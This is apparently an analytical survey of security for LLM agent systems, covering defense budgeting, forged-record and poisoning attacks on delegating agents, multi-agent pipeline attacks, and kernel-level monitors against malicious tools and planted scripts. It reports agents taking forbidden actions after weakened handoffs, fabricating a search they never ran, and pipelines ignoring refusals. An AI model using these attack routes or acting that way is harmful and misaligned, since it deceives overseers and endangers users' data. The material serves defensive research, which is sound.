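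*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) reaches the same answer for a company network where the attacker has a single target. In its model, defensive spending raises the attacker's cost at each step, and the attacker's total cost is the sum along the path. The best defense spends the whole budget on a minimum cut, for example on a firewall at the edge of the network. *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint* (Fulkerson and Harding, 1977) had already shown how to compute the solution to the equivalent problem of spending a fixed budget to make the shortest route through a network as long as possible.

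*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works out cuts that block every route for a dormant malicious instruction. The instruction might enter with the model itself, arrive later through stored memory, or spread from another agent. Scanning the model's files or filtering prompts leaves at least one of these routes open. The routes meet later, where the agent needs authority to act, so a check outside the model on what the agent may do is a good candidate for the cut.

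### What the single gate takes for granted

The 0.25 percent figure is based on the assumption that a unit of strength costs no more on a shared gate than on one path, which may be too generous. A gate for all four paths has to judge emails, web content, reports and scripts, and its false alarms interrupt legitimate work on all of them. Barth and colleagues allow for such differences by giving each step a weight. They compare defense to walling off a hallway with bricks, where a wider hallway needs more bricks to reach the same height.

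In the office, suppose a unit of strength costs g on the gate and 1 on any single-path check. The gate then reaches a strength of 6/g, compared with 1.5 for the equal split, so the gate is stronger when g is below 4 and the two designs tie when g is 4. When g is 2, the gate still reduces the miss rate to 5 percent.

A more serious doubt is whether money can buy a strength of 6, which means missing only one attack in 400. A tired person approving messages is unlikely to manage that. If no check can exceed a strength of 3, layering checks helps, and the owner should look for another gate on the same paths that misses different attacks. That would bring the total back to 6. If there isn't one, dividing the remaining 3 units among the four paths gives each a strength of 3.75 and a miss rate of 2.4 percent.

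They are also useful when the attacker can profit before reaching the final target. Barth and colleagues give the example of a web server that has some value to an attacker and sits in front of a more valuable database. The best defense splits the budget equally between the two, which limits the attacker's return to 1 per unit spent. Putting the whole budget on the server raises that return to 5, because the database is then easy to take, while putting it all on the database lets the attacker take the server without spending anything. A gate on outgoing messages has the same limitation if a thief can also profit from corrupting the company's files.

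### Accidents and attackers

The assistant can also do harm without an attacker, for example when a customer's badly worded email leads it to send the wrong file. Such accidents arrive on each path in roughly fixed proportions, however the owner spends the budget, so guarding against them calls for a different allocation than guarding against an attacker who chooses the path.

Let xᵢ be the strength of path i, Lᵢ the loss if something harmful gets through, and qᵢ the share of accidents that arrive there. The average loss per accident is the sum of qᵢ · Lᵢ · e^(−xᵢ) over all paths. A little more strength on path i reduces it at the rate qᵢ · Lᵢ · e^(−xᵢ), so the owner should move money toward the path where this number is highest until it is equal on every path that receives any. That gives

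xᵢ = ln(qᵢ · Lᵢ / λ)

where λ is the level that uses up the budget. A path with qᵢ · Lᵢ below λ gets nothing.

An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible chooses the path with the highest Lᵢ · e^(−xᵢ). Strength anywhere else is wasted, so the owner should reinforce that path until it is level with the next, then raise both, and so on. The result is

xᵢ = ln(Lᵢ / t)

where t is again set by the budget, and paths with a loss below t get nothing. The frequencies have disappeared. Where past accidents happened is no guide to where an attacker will strike. If all losses are equal, the rule gives the equal split of 1.5.

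Suppose losses differ because a script can delete files as well as leak the list, while the subagent handles less sensitive work.

| Path | Loss | Share of accidents | Strength against accidents | Strength against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | $20,000 | 70% | 3.21 | 1.33 |
| Web page | $20,000 | 20% | 1.96 | 1.33 |
| Subagent report | $10,000 | 9% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Script | $80,000 | 1% | 0.35 | 2.71 |

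The allocation for accidents reduces the average loss per accident to about $2,200, but an attacker who chose the script would cause an expected loss of $56,000. The allocation against an attacker makes the expected loss $5,300 on every path, so the figure is the same for accidents and attacks. It is the better of the two allocations when more than about 6 percent of harmful events are deliberate attacks.

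Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, find a sharper contrast because their model has no diminishing returns. The best policy against chance concentrates resources on the sites where they have the most effect, while the best policy against terrorists spreads them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of spending in proportion. In the office, spending in proportion to the possible losses would put 3.69 units on the script and leave email and web with an expected loss of about $7,900, compared with $5,300 under the attacker rule. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, summarizes earlier work by Vicki Bier and colleagues that also equalizes the damage.

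The attacker rule assumes that the attacker wants whatever hurts the owner most. A thief who wants only the client list gains nothing by deleting files, so the owner would have to predict the path from what the list is worth to the thief.

### When the attacker cannot see the defenses

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows the strength of every path. Attackers can learn much by probing software, but some defenses are unpredictable, such as a person who reviews a random tenth of all scripts. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes security games for AI oversight in which the attacker knows the odds of meeting a defense at each target, but not where the defense will be on a given day. Los Angeles International Airport has used such games to plan patrols.

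In a Colonel Blotto game, which goes back to a 1921 paper by the mathematician Émile Borel, neither side sees the other's choice. Two players divide limited budgets among several contests, and the larger allocation wins each one. Paarporn and Marden (2026) review these games in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, including a version in which the defender must win every contest and the attacker needs only one. The budgets have to hold only on average, so a player can sometimes spend more and sometimes less. If the defender has an average budget of X, the attacker has Y, and there are n points to defend, the defender succeeds with probability

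X / (2nY) if X is less than nY

1 − nY / (2X) otherwise

A defender with six times the attacker's budget succeeds 67 percent of the time when protecting four points and 92 percent when protecting one. Defending n points is like defending one point against an attacker with n times the budget.

In equilibrium, the defender draws a random amount and spends that amount on each point, while the attacker puts all its spending on one randomly chosen point. The defender's equal spending matches the equal split above. The defender randomizes the amount because each contest is winner-take-all, so an attacker who knew the amount could win by spending slightly more.

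*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) adds layers. The defender has several networks and must save all of them. A "weakest-link" network falls if the attacker wins any of its targets, and a "best-shot" network falls only if the attacker wins them all. The office's four paths correspond to four best-shot networks whose targets are the layers. Each target belongs to only one network, so the model doesn't include a gate shared by several paths.

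Effort uses up resources on both sides. The system's exposure is the number of targets in weakest-link networks plus 1/nⱼ for each best-shot network with nⱼ targets. Four paths with one check each have an exposure of 4, and adding a second layer to every path reduces it to 2. If the defender values success eight times as much as the attacker does, the attacker strikes half the time in the first case and a quarter of the time in the second. In every equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one network, and the defender guards at most one target in each best-shot network. A second layer still helps because the attacker doesn't know which layer is guarded and has to attack both. Random human review could work this way, unlike a fixed software filter that attackers can test at leisure.

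Whether an attacker should strike only one target depends on how spending determines who wins. Clark and Konrad (2007) found that the attacker should attack every target in a weakest-link network when spending more improves the odds of winning but does not guarantee it. Kovenock and Roberson, with a colleague, tested both rules in the laboratory. When the higher spender always won, attackers struck a single random target more than 80 percent of the time, as predicted. When spending only improved the odds, they still did so almost 45 percent of the time, and attacked all the targets less than 30 percent of the time. Attackers who use email are less likely to limit themselves to one path, since they have little reason to when they pay a cent per try.

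### Waiting to see which attacks work

An owner who doesn't know which paths an attacker can use can defend them all in advance, or wait for an attack and then close the path it used. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore show in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009) that waiting can be rational. In their model, the attacker repeatedly exploits the cheapest remaining opening, as long as it is profitable, and the defender is unsure which opening that is. The more uncertain the defender is, the more likely early spending is to go to defenses that no attacker would have tested, so low spending before the first attack is not always careless.

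For example, if closing each of the office's four paths costs $10,000, closing all four in advance costs $40,000. Each successful attack costs $5,000. If the operator waits to close a path until an attack succeeds there, and the attacker can profitably use only one path, the total is $15,000 for one loss and one repair. The total rises to $30,000 with two usable paths and $45,000 with three, which is more than closing all four in advance. In general, with k usable paths out of n, waiting is cheaper if k losses cost less than the n − k repairs it avoids.

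Barth and colleagues prove a more general result for a defender who initially knows nothing about the system's weaknesses. After each attack, the defender moves some of the budget from steps the attacker did not use to steps the attacker used, taking all past attacks into account. Over time, the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed defense planned with full knowledge. For ten steps of equal weight, the bound on the difference is 14 percent of the defender's budget after 100 attacks and about 1 percent after 10,000. The defender must therefore survive many attacks before the guarantee becomes useful, and must be able to move money freely between steps.

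The number of attacks each repair stops also matters. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) considers a defender who finds one attack at a time at random and repairs it for good. In this model, a system open to 1,000 different attacks needs about 7,500 rounds on average if each repair stops only the attack found. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family, the average drops to about 29 rounds. Blocking the exact wording of a malicious email stops only that attack, while closing the path the email used comes closer to stopping a whole family.

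Majumdar and Chavan also compare finding weaknesses before an attack with repairing the damage afterward. Let m be the rate at which the defender finds a weakness, μ the rate of repair after a break-in, v the attacker's gain for each day of access, r the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort, and c the cost of that effort. The attacker gives up when

m · μ ≥ v · r / c

A defender who repairs twice as fast therefore needs only half the rate of discovery. Deterrence isn't always worth the cost. When discovery is expensive, the defender does best to buy none beyond what is already in place. At intermediate prices, the defender does best to buy some and tolerate the remaining attacks.

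This substitution works because the attacker's gain grows with how long the break-in lasts. But an attacker can steal a client list in a single message. If the attacker collects the whole prize G at once, the same calculation gives m ≥ G · r / c, which does not depend on the speed of repair. Majumdar and Chavan make the related point that incident reports can help prevent a repetition but come after the first harm.

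Waiting therefore fails when one loss outweighs all the repairs that waiting might save. In the example with one usable path, that happens once an attack costs more than $30,000. Waiting also fails when an attack is catastrophic because, as Barth and colleagues put it, there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. The owner can restore a deleted file from a backup, and so may reasonably wait to see which scripts cause trouble. But a leaked client list can't be made secret again, so every path to it needs its defense before the first attack.

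## Are real agent systems only as safe as their weakest component?

An orchestrator and its subagent look like two layers of defense on one path, and their strengths would add up if they were independent. Wang and Mannby tested this arrangement in two commercial coding agents and concluded that an agentic system "is only as safe as its weakest link". Their data support the narrower claim that a strong model gives little protection against false evidence it knows only from a weaker model's summary. The amount of protection depends on the attack.

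### A forged record among genuine ones

The experiment used 180 short items about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. Each item had a question with two possible answers, such as which of two characters had designed an agreement. The record with the right answer was in a folder with other files. Wang and Mannby added forged files that supported the wrong answer but left the genuine record in place, so a careful reader could always find the right answer.

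The forgeries normally had two detectable signs. They were older than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked the accession line, a catalog entry that every genuine record carried. There were six kinds:

- a correction notice, stating that someone had amended the earlier record;
- an archivist's note, signed with a senior title, claiming that people had misread the record;
- repetition, in which several later sources gave the false answer;
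- a combination of these three, with five forged documents in a folder of 35 files;
- a clean correction notice, without the two signs;
- a plain instruction to the reader, as in ordinary prompt injection.

The models resisted the plain instruction wherever Wang and Mannby tried it. The other forgeries only had to look like records.

In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the subagent was the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the pair was GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. The third system, the reference harness, was a 200-line program that Wang and Mannby wrote to control every part. The orchestrator either searched the folder itself or relied on a subagent's report. Claude Code enforced delegation by withholding the orchestrator's file tools. Codex has no such setting, so Wang and Mannby instructed the orchestrator to delegate and checked each run. A wrong answer counted as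 harm only if the model had answered correctly without the forgery.

### What the weaker reader changed

The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180. A dash marks a comparison that Wang and Mannby did not run.

| System and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | With weaker subagent | With equally strong subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
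| Claude Code, combination | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, repetition | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Reference harness, combination | 27 | – | 149 | – |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, combination | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Claude Code, clean correction | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, clean correction | 180 | – | 180 | – |

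The clearest example is the combined forgery in Claude Code, which succeeded against Opus 5 once when Opus 5 read the files itself and 75 times when Haiku 4.5 read them instead.

The results were similar in the reference harness. Three strong orchestrators made no errors in 540 trials when they read the files themselves. When subagents read the files for them, they made 553 errors in 900 trials with weaker subagents and 11 in 540 with equally strong ones. Errors became more frequent as the subagent got weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong answer in 148 of 180 trials with the small open model gpt-oss-20b as its reader, 98 with GPT-4o mini, and 4 with a second copy of itself.

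Wang and Mannby's headline figure of two errors in 1,080 direct trials covers only the forgeries that strong models could detect. Across every row of the table and the 540 repetition trials, strong models working alone made 686 errors in 2,340 trials. When a forgery had neither sign, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol accepted it almost every time. Wang and Mannby acknowledge this and place the problem in "one window", where a careful reader would catch the forgery but a careless one is given the job. Outside that window, using a better subagent does not help.

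### Ruling out other explanations

When Wang and Mannby had the orchestrators delegate work on a folder with no forgeries, neither product made an error in 180 trials, so delegation probably doesn't cause errors simply because a summary is less accurate than the original. The results with equally strong subagents also rule out the explanation that any handoff between two models lets the forgery through.

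The paper also notes that delegation changes the task. An orchestrator that delegates usually asks the subagent to summarize the files, while one that reads the files itself has to choose between two named candidates. The paper describes a control in which the subagent receives the direct question word for word, but reports no result for it. Strong subagents did well even with the looser request, so the wording cannot account for the whole effect, though it could still make a weak subagent do worse.

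How a forged report is delivered also affects whether orchestrators accept it. They accepted one in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a subagent's result, but in only 18 of 39 when byte-identical text arrived as a message from a fellow agent.

Repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13 percent of the time, so the difference between 22 and 20 errors means little, but the jump from 1 to 75 is far too large to be noise. Smaller tests with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive produced no errors in 59 direct trials and 32 errors in 60 delegated trials. The attack did not work on a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search.

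Invented files in a folder are quite different from pages on the open web. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, added as few as 13 words to a single frequently retrieved page. Agents that write research reports retrieved the planted text in 57 to 76 percent of runs on a topic and cited it in 38 to 51 percent of their reports. This makes the office assistant's report path realistic, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from delegation.

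### What a summary leaves out

Claude Code exposes the subagent's reports, so Wang and Mannby could see what reached the orchestrator. Opus 5 pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 trials when it opened the combined forgery itself, but Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in its reports in only 96. The equivalent in the office assistant would be a report that gives the delivery partner's new address but omits that the page announcing it is older than the address on file.

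Of the 84 reports that omitted the warning sign, 54 (64 percent) led to a wrong answer, compared with 21 of the 96 reports (22 percent) that kept it. When Opus 5 read the same files, the rate was less than 1 percent. The orchestrator therefore also failed, since it had the warning in those 21 cases and went ahead anyway.

The archivist's note complicates the explanation. Haiku's reports dropped the sign even more often, in 125 of 180 trials, yet only 16 of those trials led to harm. The harm rate was 13 percent without the sign and 7 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The reports were not randomly assigned to keep or drop the sign, so those that dropped it may have differed in other ways, such as sounding more certain.

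Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation also removes the occasion to verify. With the combined forgery, the orchestrator averaged 6.3 tool-using turns when it read for itself and 3.2 when it delegated. They call this explanation a hypothesis because they never forced or forbade a check of the original record while holding delegation fixed.

Other experiments have found that handoffs lose qualifications more readily than facts. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models retold a news story to one another up to 100 times. The place, the organization and the central figures tended to survive, while quotations, hedges and other qualifying language disappeared quickly. Asking the last model to write for a human reader restored almost none of what was lost.

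Agents can also pass on a warning in a weaker form. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 1,296 office scenarios in which a reviewing model correctly spotted an obstacle, such as missing approval to share a file. Another model then wrote a handoff for the agent that would act. The acting agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8 percent of cases when the handoff left the approval for someone downstream to sort out, and in none when the agent received the original finding.

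Restoring the full description of the obstacle to a set of damaged handoffs reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2 percent to zero. In a related test, adding only a label that marked the obstacle as a stop had the same effect, while adding only the missing requirement left the rate at 73.4 percent. These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues produced the bad handoffs deliberately and the acting agent's instructions let it proceed past a mere caveat. The comparison between repairs is more useful, because it shows that an agent needs to know what a finding forbids as well as what the finding was.

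Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, studied claims that appear on several web pages but all go back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. When they asked GPT-4o directly about the sourcing, it judged 97 of 100 cases correctly. When they passed on only its written summaries, 76 of the 100 resulting answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to each summary cut this to 3.

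GPT-4o made the same mistake in 72 of 100 cases when it had the pages and answered an ordinary question, so the handoff can't be blamed for all 76. It could recognize a weak source when asked, but mostly didn't do so otherwise. A required field for the source's reliability may therefore help even without delegation. When such a field contained a correct verdict, four inexpensive OpenAI models accepted none of 400 weak claims and all 384 well-supported ones. But someone has to supply that verdict, and the model reading the source may be too weak to do it. GPT-4o mini labeled 41 of 60 secondhand reports as firsthand, even when given an explicit list of who told whom.

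### Why five aggregators repeated the error

In another experiment, Wang and Mannby simulated a chain of three agents, with text in the prompt instead of a folder of files. An attacker argued with a worker, the worker reported its conclusion, and an aggregator gave the final answer without seeing the attack or the source. Wang and Mannby tried five models as the aggregator: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

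The attacker fooled the worker in 757 of 780 trials, and the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of those. Every aggregator had an overall error rate between 94.7 and 98.0 percent, but none made any errors when the worker was honest.

The aggregators had no way to do better, because the question concerned an invented event and the worker's report was the only evidence. A careful human editor in their position would also have repeated the report or declined to answer. When Wang and Mannby gave the aggregators the source, errors fell to 0 of 780, even though the workers were just as corrupted as before.

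*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) describes a similar dependence on one report. When a manager gave each subtask to one agent and one of those agents was malicious, the attack always succeeded. Assigning 5 to 20 agents to each subtask, with a fifth of one group malicious, reduced the attack's success rate only slightly, so collecting more reports is a poor substitute for checking the evidence itself.

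Seeing the source protected weak models too. In a test of 13 models, an attacker who posed as an expert and cited evidence got Claude Haiku 4.5 to abandon its correct answer in 112 of 180 trials when the source was hidden, and in none when it was visible. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, still gave in when it could see the source.

The source in these tests was genuine, though. The clean correction notice fooled strong models that had every file available, so showing the orchestrator the original document will not help if that document is a good forgery.

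In Claude Code and Codex, the orchestrator can usually go back to the files, so there are more ways to repair the problem. In a smaller test on a real harness, the wrong answer came back in 15 of 40 trials. This fell to 3 of 40 when the subagent had to quote the original record, 1 of 40 with a warning that the files might be unreliable, and 0 of 40 when the orchestrator was told to read the record itself. Forty trials each are too few to show which works best. The warning takes the least work, but it may also lead the orchestrator to distrust genuine records, and Wang and Mannby give no false alarm rate for it.

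### Do the counts fit the weakest-link rule?

If a system were exactly as safe as its weakest component, it would fail as often as its weaker model. Under the best-shot rule, it would fail as often as the stronger model, and with independent layers it would fail even less often. Three of the comparisons include results for each model alone, so we can calculate how many errors each rule implies in 180 trials.

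| System and forgery | Weakest link | Best shot | Independent layers | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 22 | 1 | Fewer than 1 | 20 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 58 | 0 | Fewer than 1 | 44 |
| Claude Code, combination | 136 | 1 | Fewer than 1 | 75 |

The weakest-link rule comes closest in the first two cases. In the third, the observed figure lies almost midway between the two models. In the units of strength from the budget calculations, Haiku 4.5 scores 0.28 against the combined forgery and the whole system scores 0.88. Opus 5 therefore adds about 0.6, compared with 5.2 when it reads for itself, so the second layer still helps but loses most of its strength.

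Even this comparison is rough, because Haiku answered a question in one condition and wrote a summary in the other. Haiku's result on a particular fact also didn't help predict the system's. With the combined forgery, the system failed on 42 percent of the facts that Haiku got wrong on its own (57 of 136) and 41 percent of those it got right (18 of 44).

It can also be unclear which component is weakest. In simulated tests of 18 models, a forged document changed Claude Sonnet 5's correct answer every time, while another agent's unsupported claim never did. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 8 percent and 51 percent. Across all 18 models, those better at resisting one attack tended to be worse at resisting the other. An operator who ranked models by general ability and replaced the lowest-ranked one could therefore make the system more vulnerable to some attacks.

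### Ten agents and four attacks

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* that the architecture determines whether an attack succeeds and that the choice of model hardly matters. Their test pipeline had ten agents: an orchestrator, a planner, two researchers, an analyst, a coder, a reviewer, a critic, a summarizer and a validator. They ran it with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

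| Attack | Method | What counts as success | Success rates across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions in retrieved content | The content passes at least two handoffs with no warning | 61–72% |
| Consensus poisoning | False plans and fake approvals from the reviewer and critic | The orchestrator accepts the result without verifying it | 79–83% |
| Plan hijacking | False signals that the task is complete | Compliance with the plan falls below half | 81–86% |
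| Agent substitution | Impostors in place of real agents | Later agents accept and forward the impostor's output | 76–78% |

The text calls prompt injection the "most effective" attack, although its success rates are the lowest of the four. It reduced the accuracy of the final answers most, so it may be the most damaging attack when it works. The number of trials is also inconsistent. Twenty tasks with three variants of four attacks on three models would give 720 attack runs, but the paper reports 1,080 attack runs and 90 clean runs, which both fit 30 tasks.

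Bappy and colleagues report a maximum difference of 7 percentage points between models and a difference of 25 points between prompt injection and plan hijacking. They take the roughly fourfold ratio as evidence that architecture matters more than the choice of model. But their range for prompt injection spans 11 points, which exceeds the 7-point maximum. The 25 points also separate the lowest prompt injection rate from the highest plan hijacking rate, which may belong to different models. If GPT-5-mini had the highest prompt injection rate, 72 percent, as the text implies, its gap between the two attacks was at most 14 points.

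Even with correct arithmetic, the argument would fail because it treats a difference between attacks as a difference between architectures. The attacks had different definitions of success and gave the attacker different powers, and some placed impostors inside the pipeline. Bappy and colleagues tested only one pipeline, so they could not observe the effect of changing the architecture. Their formal argument has the same gap. They define success as the probability that a message violates a missing check, then note that the formula has no term for the model. But models write the messages, so a model that refuses a planted instruction changes that probability.

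They also find 452 errors in 147 recorded runs of ordinary agent systems. An attacker might be able to provoke such errors, but these happened by accident. Their example for prompt injection is an agent that described the results of a search it had never run.

Their finding on recovery is more persuasive. Once an attack succeeded, the pipeline rarely recovered the right answer. The best recovery rate was 22 percent, and every model stayed below 10 percent under prompt injection and plan hijacking. The pipeline had a reviewer, a critic and a validator, but they checked plan compliance, consistency and confidence. A false claim can pass all of those checks if no agent goes back to the source.

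### Changing the design and the model

An experiment has to vary both architecture and model to compare their effects. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, using 13 designs and six models. They studied users who ask for something harmful, a different threat from planted content, but their comparison is much better suited to the question. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful browser tasks that each system completed. Every agent in a row runs on the same model.

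| Model | Single agent | Orchestrator and one executor, step by step | Orchestrator and two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 3 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 11 | 40 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 31 | 42 |

Changing the design moves the rate from 3 to 38 percent with GPT-4o, and changing the model in the two-specialist design moves it from 1 to 42 percent. Both factors have large effects, and they interact, since a design that is dangerous with GPT-4o makes almost no difference with GPT-5.4. Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise to splitting up the task. A specialist that receives only "fill in this field" has no information about what the field is for, and stronger models seem better at recognizing harm from a fragment.

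These results are evidence against the claim that an agent system is only as safe as its weakest component. When every agent is GPT-4o, the system can be more than three times as safe as GPT-4o alone, or nearly four times as dangerous. The claim implies that the two should be about equally safe, because the system's weakest and strongest components are the same model.

The safest design also depends on the task. On browser tasks with GPT-4o and four specialist agents, the rate of harmful completions was 31 percent with a central orchestrator and 16 percent when work passed down a fixed chain. On requests for harmful code, the rate was 17.5 percent with the orchestrator and 42.5 percent with the chain. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the chain's order of design, code, review and test made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

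The older experiments in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) support the same conclusion for errors that come from inside the system. A faulty agent reduced accuracy by 5.5 percentage points in a hierarchy, 10.5 in a flat group and 23.7 in a chain. In the hierarchy, a higher-level agent saw several answers to the same subtask, so it could compare the bad one with the others.

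Arora and colleagues compared five multi-agent designs, all running on GPT-4o and built with common software frameworks. On RedCode, where completing fewer tasks is safer, completion rates ranged from 24.5 percent to 83.7 percent, and the highest rate came from a centralized pipeline. On a benchmark that adds malicious instructions to the user's request, results ranged from 70.7 to 99.0 percent, with a single agent at 81.5 percent. Centralized designs appeared near both ends of this second range, so having a central orchestrator did not by itself determine the result.

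One weakness was giving subagents very small steps. In the Magentic-One framework, the orchestrator tells a browsing agent to open a site or click a button, while in LangGraph it hands over a whole subtask. Magentic-One completed 33.6 percent of harmful web tasks and LangGraph 16.8 percent, though the frameworks also differ in other ways, such as how they plan. A single agent completed 46 percent of the same tasks, so both frameworks were safer than no delegation on these tasks, although the paper describes Magentic-One's rate as increased.

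Ignored refusals were another weakness. In 43.6 percent of runs testing OpenAI's agent framework with the added malicious instructions, the planner refused or gave a warning and the system carried on anyway. Systems ignored a subagent's refusal or warning in at most 4.7 percent of runs on any benchmark.

The role that provided the protection depended on the model. The next table gives the share of openly harmful AgentHarm requests that the planner or a subagent stopped, for GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen3 30B.

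| Framework | GPT-4o: planner | GPT-4o: subagent | Qwen3: planner | Qwen3: subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 78.7% | 4.7% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI Agents | 87.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 59.1% |
| Magentic-One | 3.5% | 52.0% | 0% | 81.9% |

In OpenAI's framework, switching the model from GPT-4o to Qwen3 moved nearly all the protection from the planner to the subagents. An operator who had tested the GPT-4o version might reasonably have removed the subagents' safety instructions as redundant, but with Qwen3 the subagents stopped more than half of the harmful requests.

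## Can one check on every path protect the whole system?

When Arora and colleagues changed the model behind one pipeline, nearly all of its protection moved from the planner to the subagents. A check outside the models, at a point that every path crosses, would stay in place when the model changed. In the budget example, such a check did far better than separate checks on four paths, but it became useless once a script could bypass it. Its value depends on whether every path crosses it and how often it decides correctly. Prototypes from the autumn of 2026 cover nearly every path, but their decisions are less dependable.

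### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing defenses mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a panel's work on a harder case, in which a malicious user has a legitimate account and can run any program. The panel favored a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

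Anderson requires the mechanism to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamperproof and small.

Anderson's example of a failure is GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that restriction. The operating system therefore had to count as part of the monitor. Together with its supporting software, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. Several teams of testers had already broken into it.

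*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes a similar requirement, called complete mediation, among eight design principles. The web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes their definition: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Zhang and colleagues apply the principle to agents and add that the check must happen at each attempt, not just the first.

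The office assistant needs confinement on its script path, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Here, the borrowed program is the free script that tidies the client list.

### What a check on tool calls can see

Suppose the office company extends its check from outgoing messages to every tool call. On the script path, the check receives a call to run the clean-up script on the client list. It allows the call because the program and the file both fit the owner's request. A harmless script would have produced the same call. The script's network connection is not a tool call, so the check cannot refuse it. The check could read the script first, but Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, point out that a program's file and network operations are often hard to predict from its text.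 They also tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands before they run, and it did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

A malicious tool exploits the same gap. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a code change is well formed, as advertised, but also deletes the file that holds the computer's group passwords. The agent receives a correct validation result, so it has no reason to suspect anything.

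Neither the script nor the tool can do this damage without the kernel, the core of the operating system. A process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open or delete a file or connect to a network. A check on these calls applies whether the request comes from a declared tool, a downloaded script or a program the agent wrote a minute ago. It can refuse the network connection and still let the script sort the list.

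Anderson observed that a computer of that time could run a reasonably secure query system if users could only make queries, not write programs. An agent with a few fixed tools that do only what they claim to do is like a user who can only make queries, and a check on its tool calls may cover everything it can do. An agent with a shell is more like a user who can write programs.

The drawback of checking system calls is that a call reveals little about its purpose. Installing a software package and stealing a file both appear as an encrypted connection to a numerical address. Joos and Pradel therefore route outgoing traffic through a proxy, a relay program that decrypts web requests and passes their full address and contents to the check.

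### 340 attacks by four routes

AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel's system, holds each system call until it decides whether to allow it. A fixed list of 60 permissions covers routine operations such as running system programs. For requests outside the list, a language model called the arbiter receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for making it. The arbiter judges whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. It refuses anything unsafe, and it must be more certain that an access is safe when the access seems less necessary.

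Joos and Pradel tested this on a coding agent that was fixing real software bugs. They combined 85 harmful goals, such as deleting a system file or stealing data, with four routes:

- an instruction to run a harmful command, added to the task description;
- a malicious tool;
- a planted script, which the task description told the agent to run;
- a poisoned code repository, whose harmful code ran when the agent ran the project's tests.

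The table compares AgentBouncer with several other defenses by attack success rate on each route. The last column gives the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. AgentSpec matches tool calls against handwritten rules, and Drift compares them with a plan made at the start. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, checked either the initial prompt or each tool call. AgentSentinel monitors what happens while a tool runs and kills the process if it detects something unsafe.

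| Defense | Injected command | Malicious tool | Planted script | Poisoned repository | All routes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama Guard on the prompt | 50.6% | 100% | 87.1% | 98.8% | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Drift | 34.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSpec | 5.9% | 89.4% | 0% | 20.0% | 28.8% | 63.5% |
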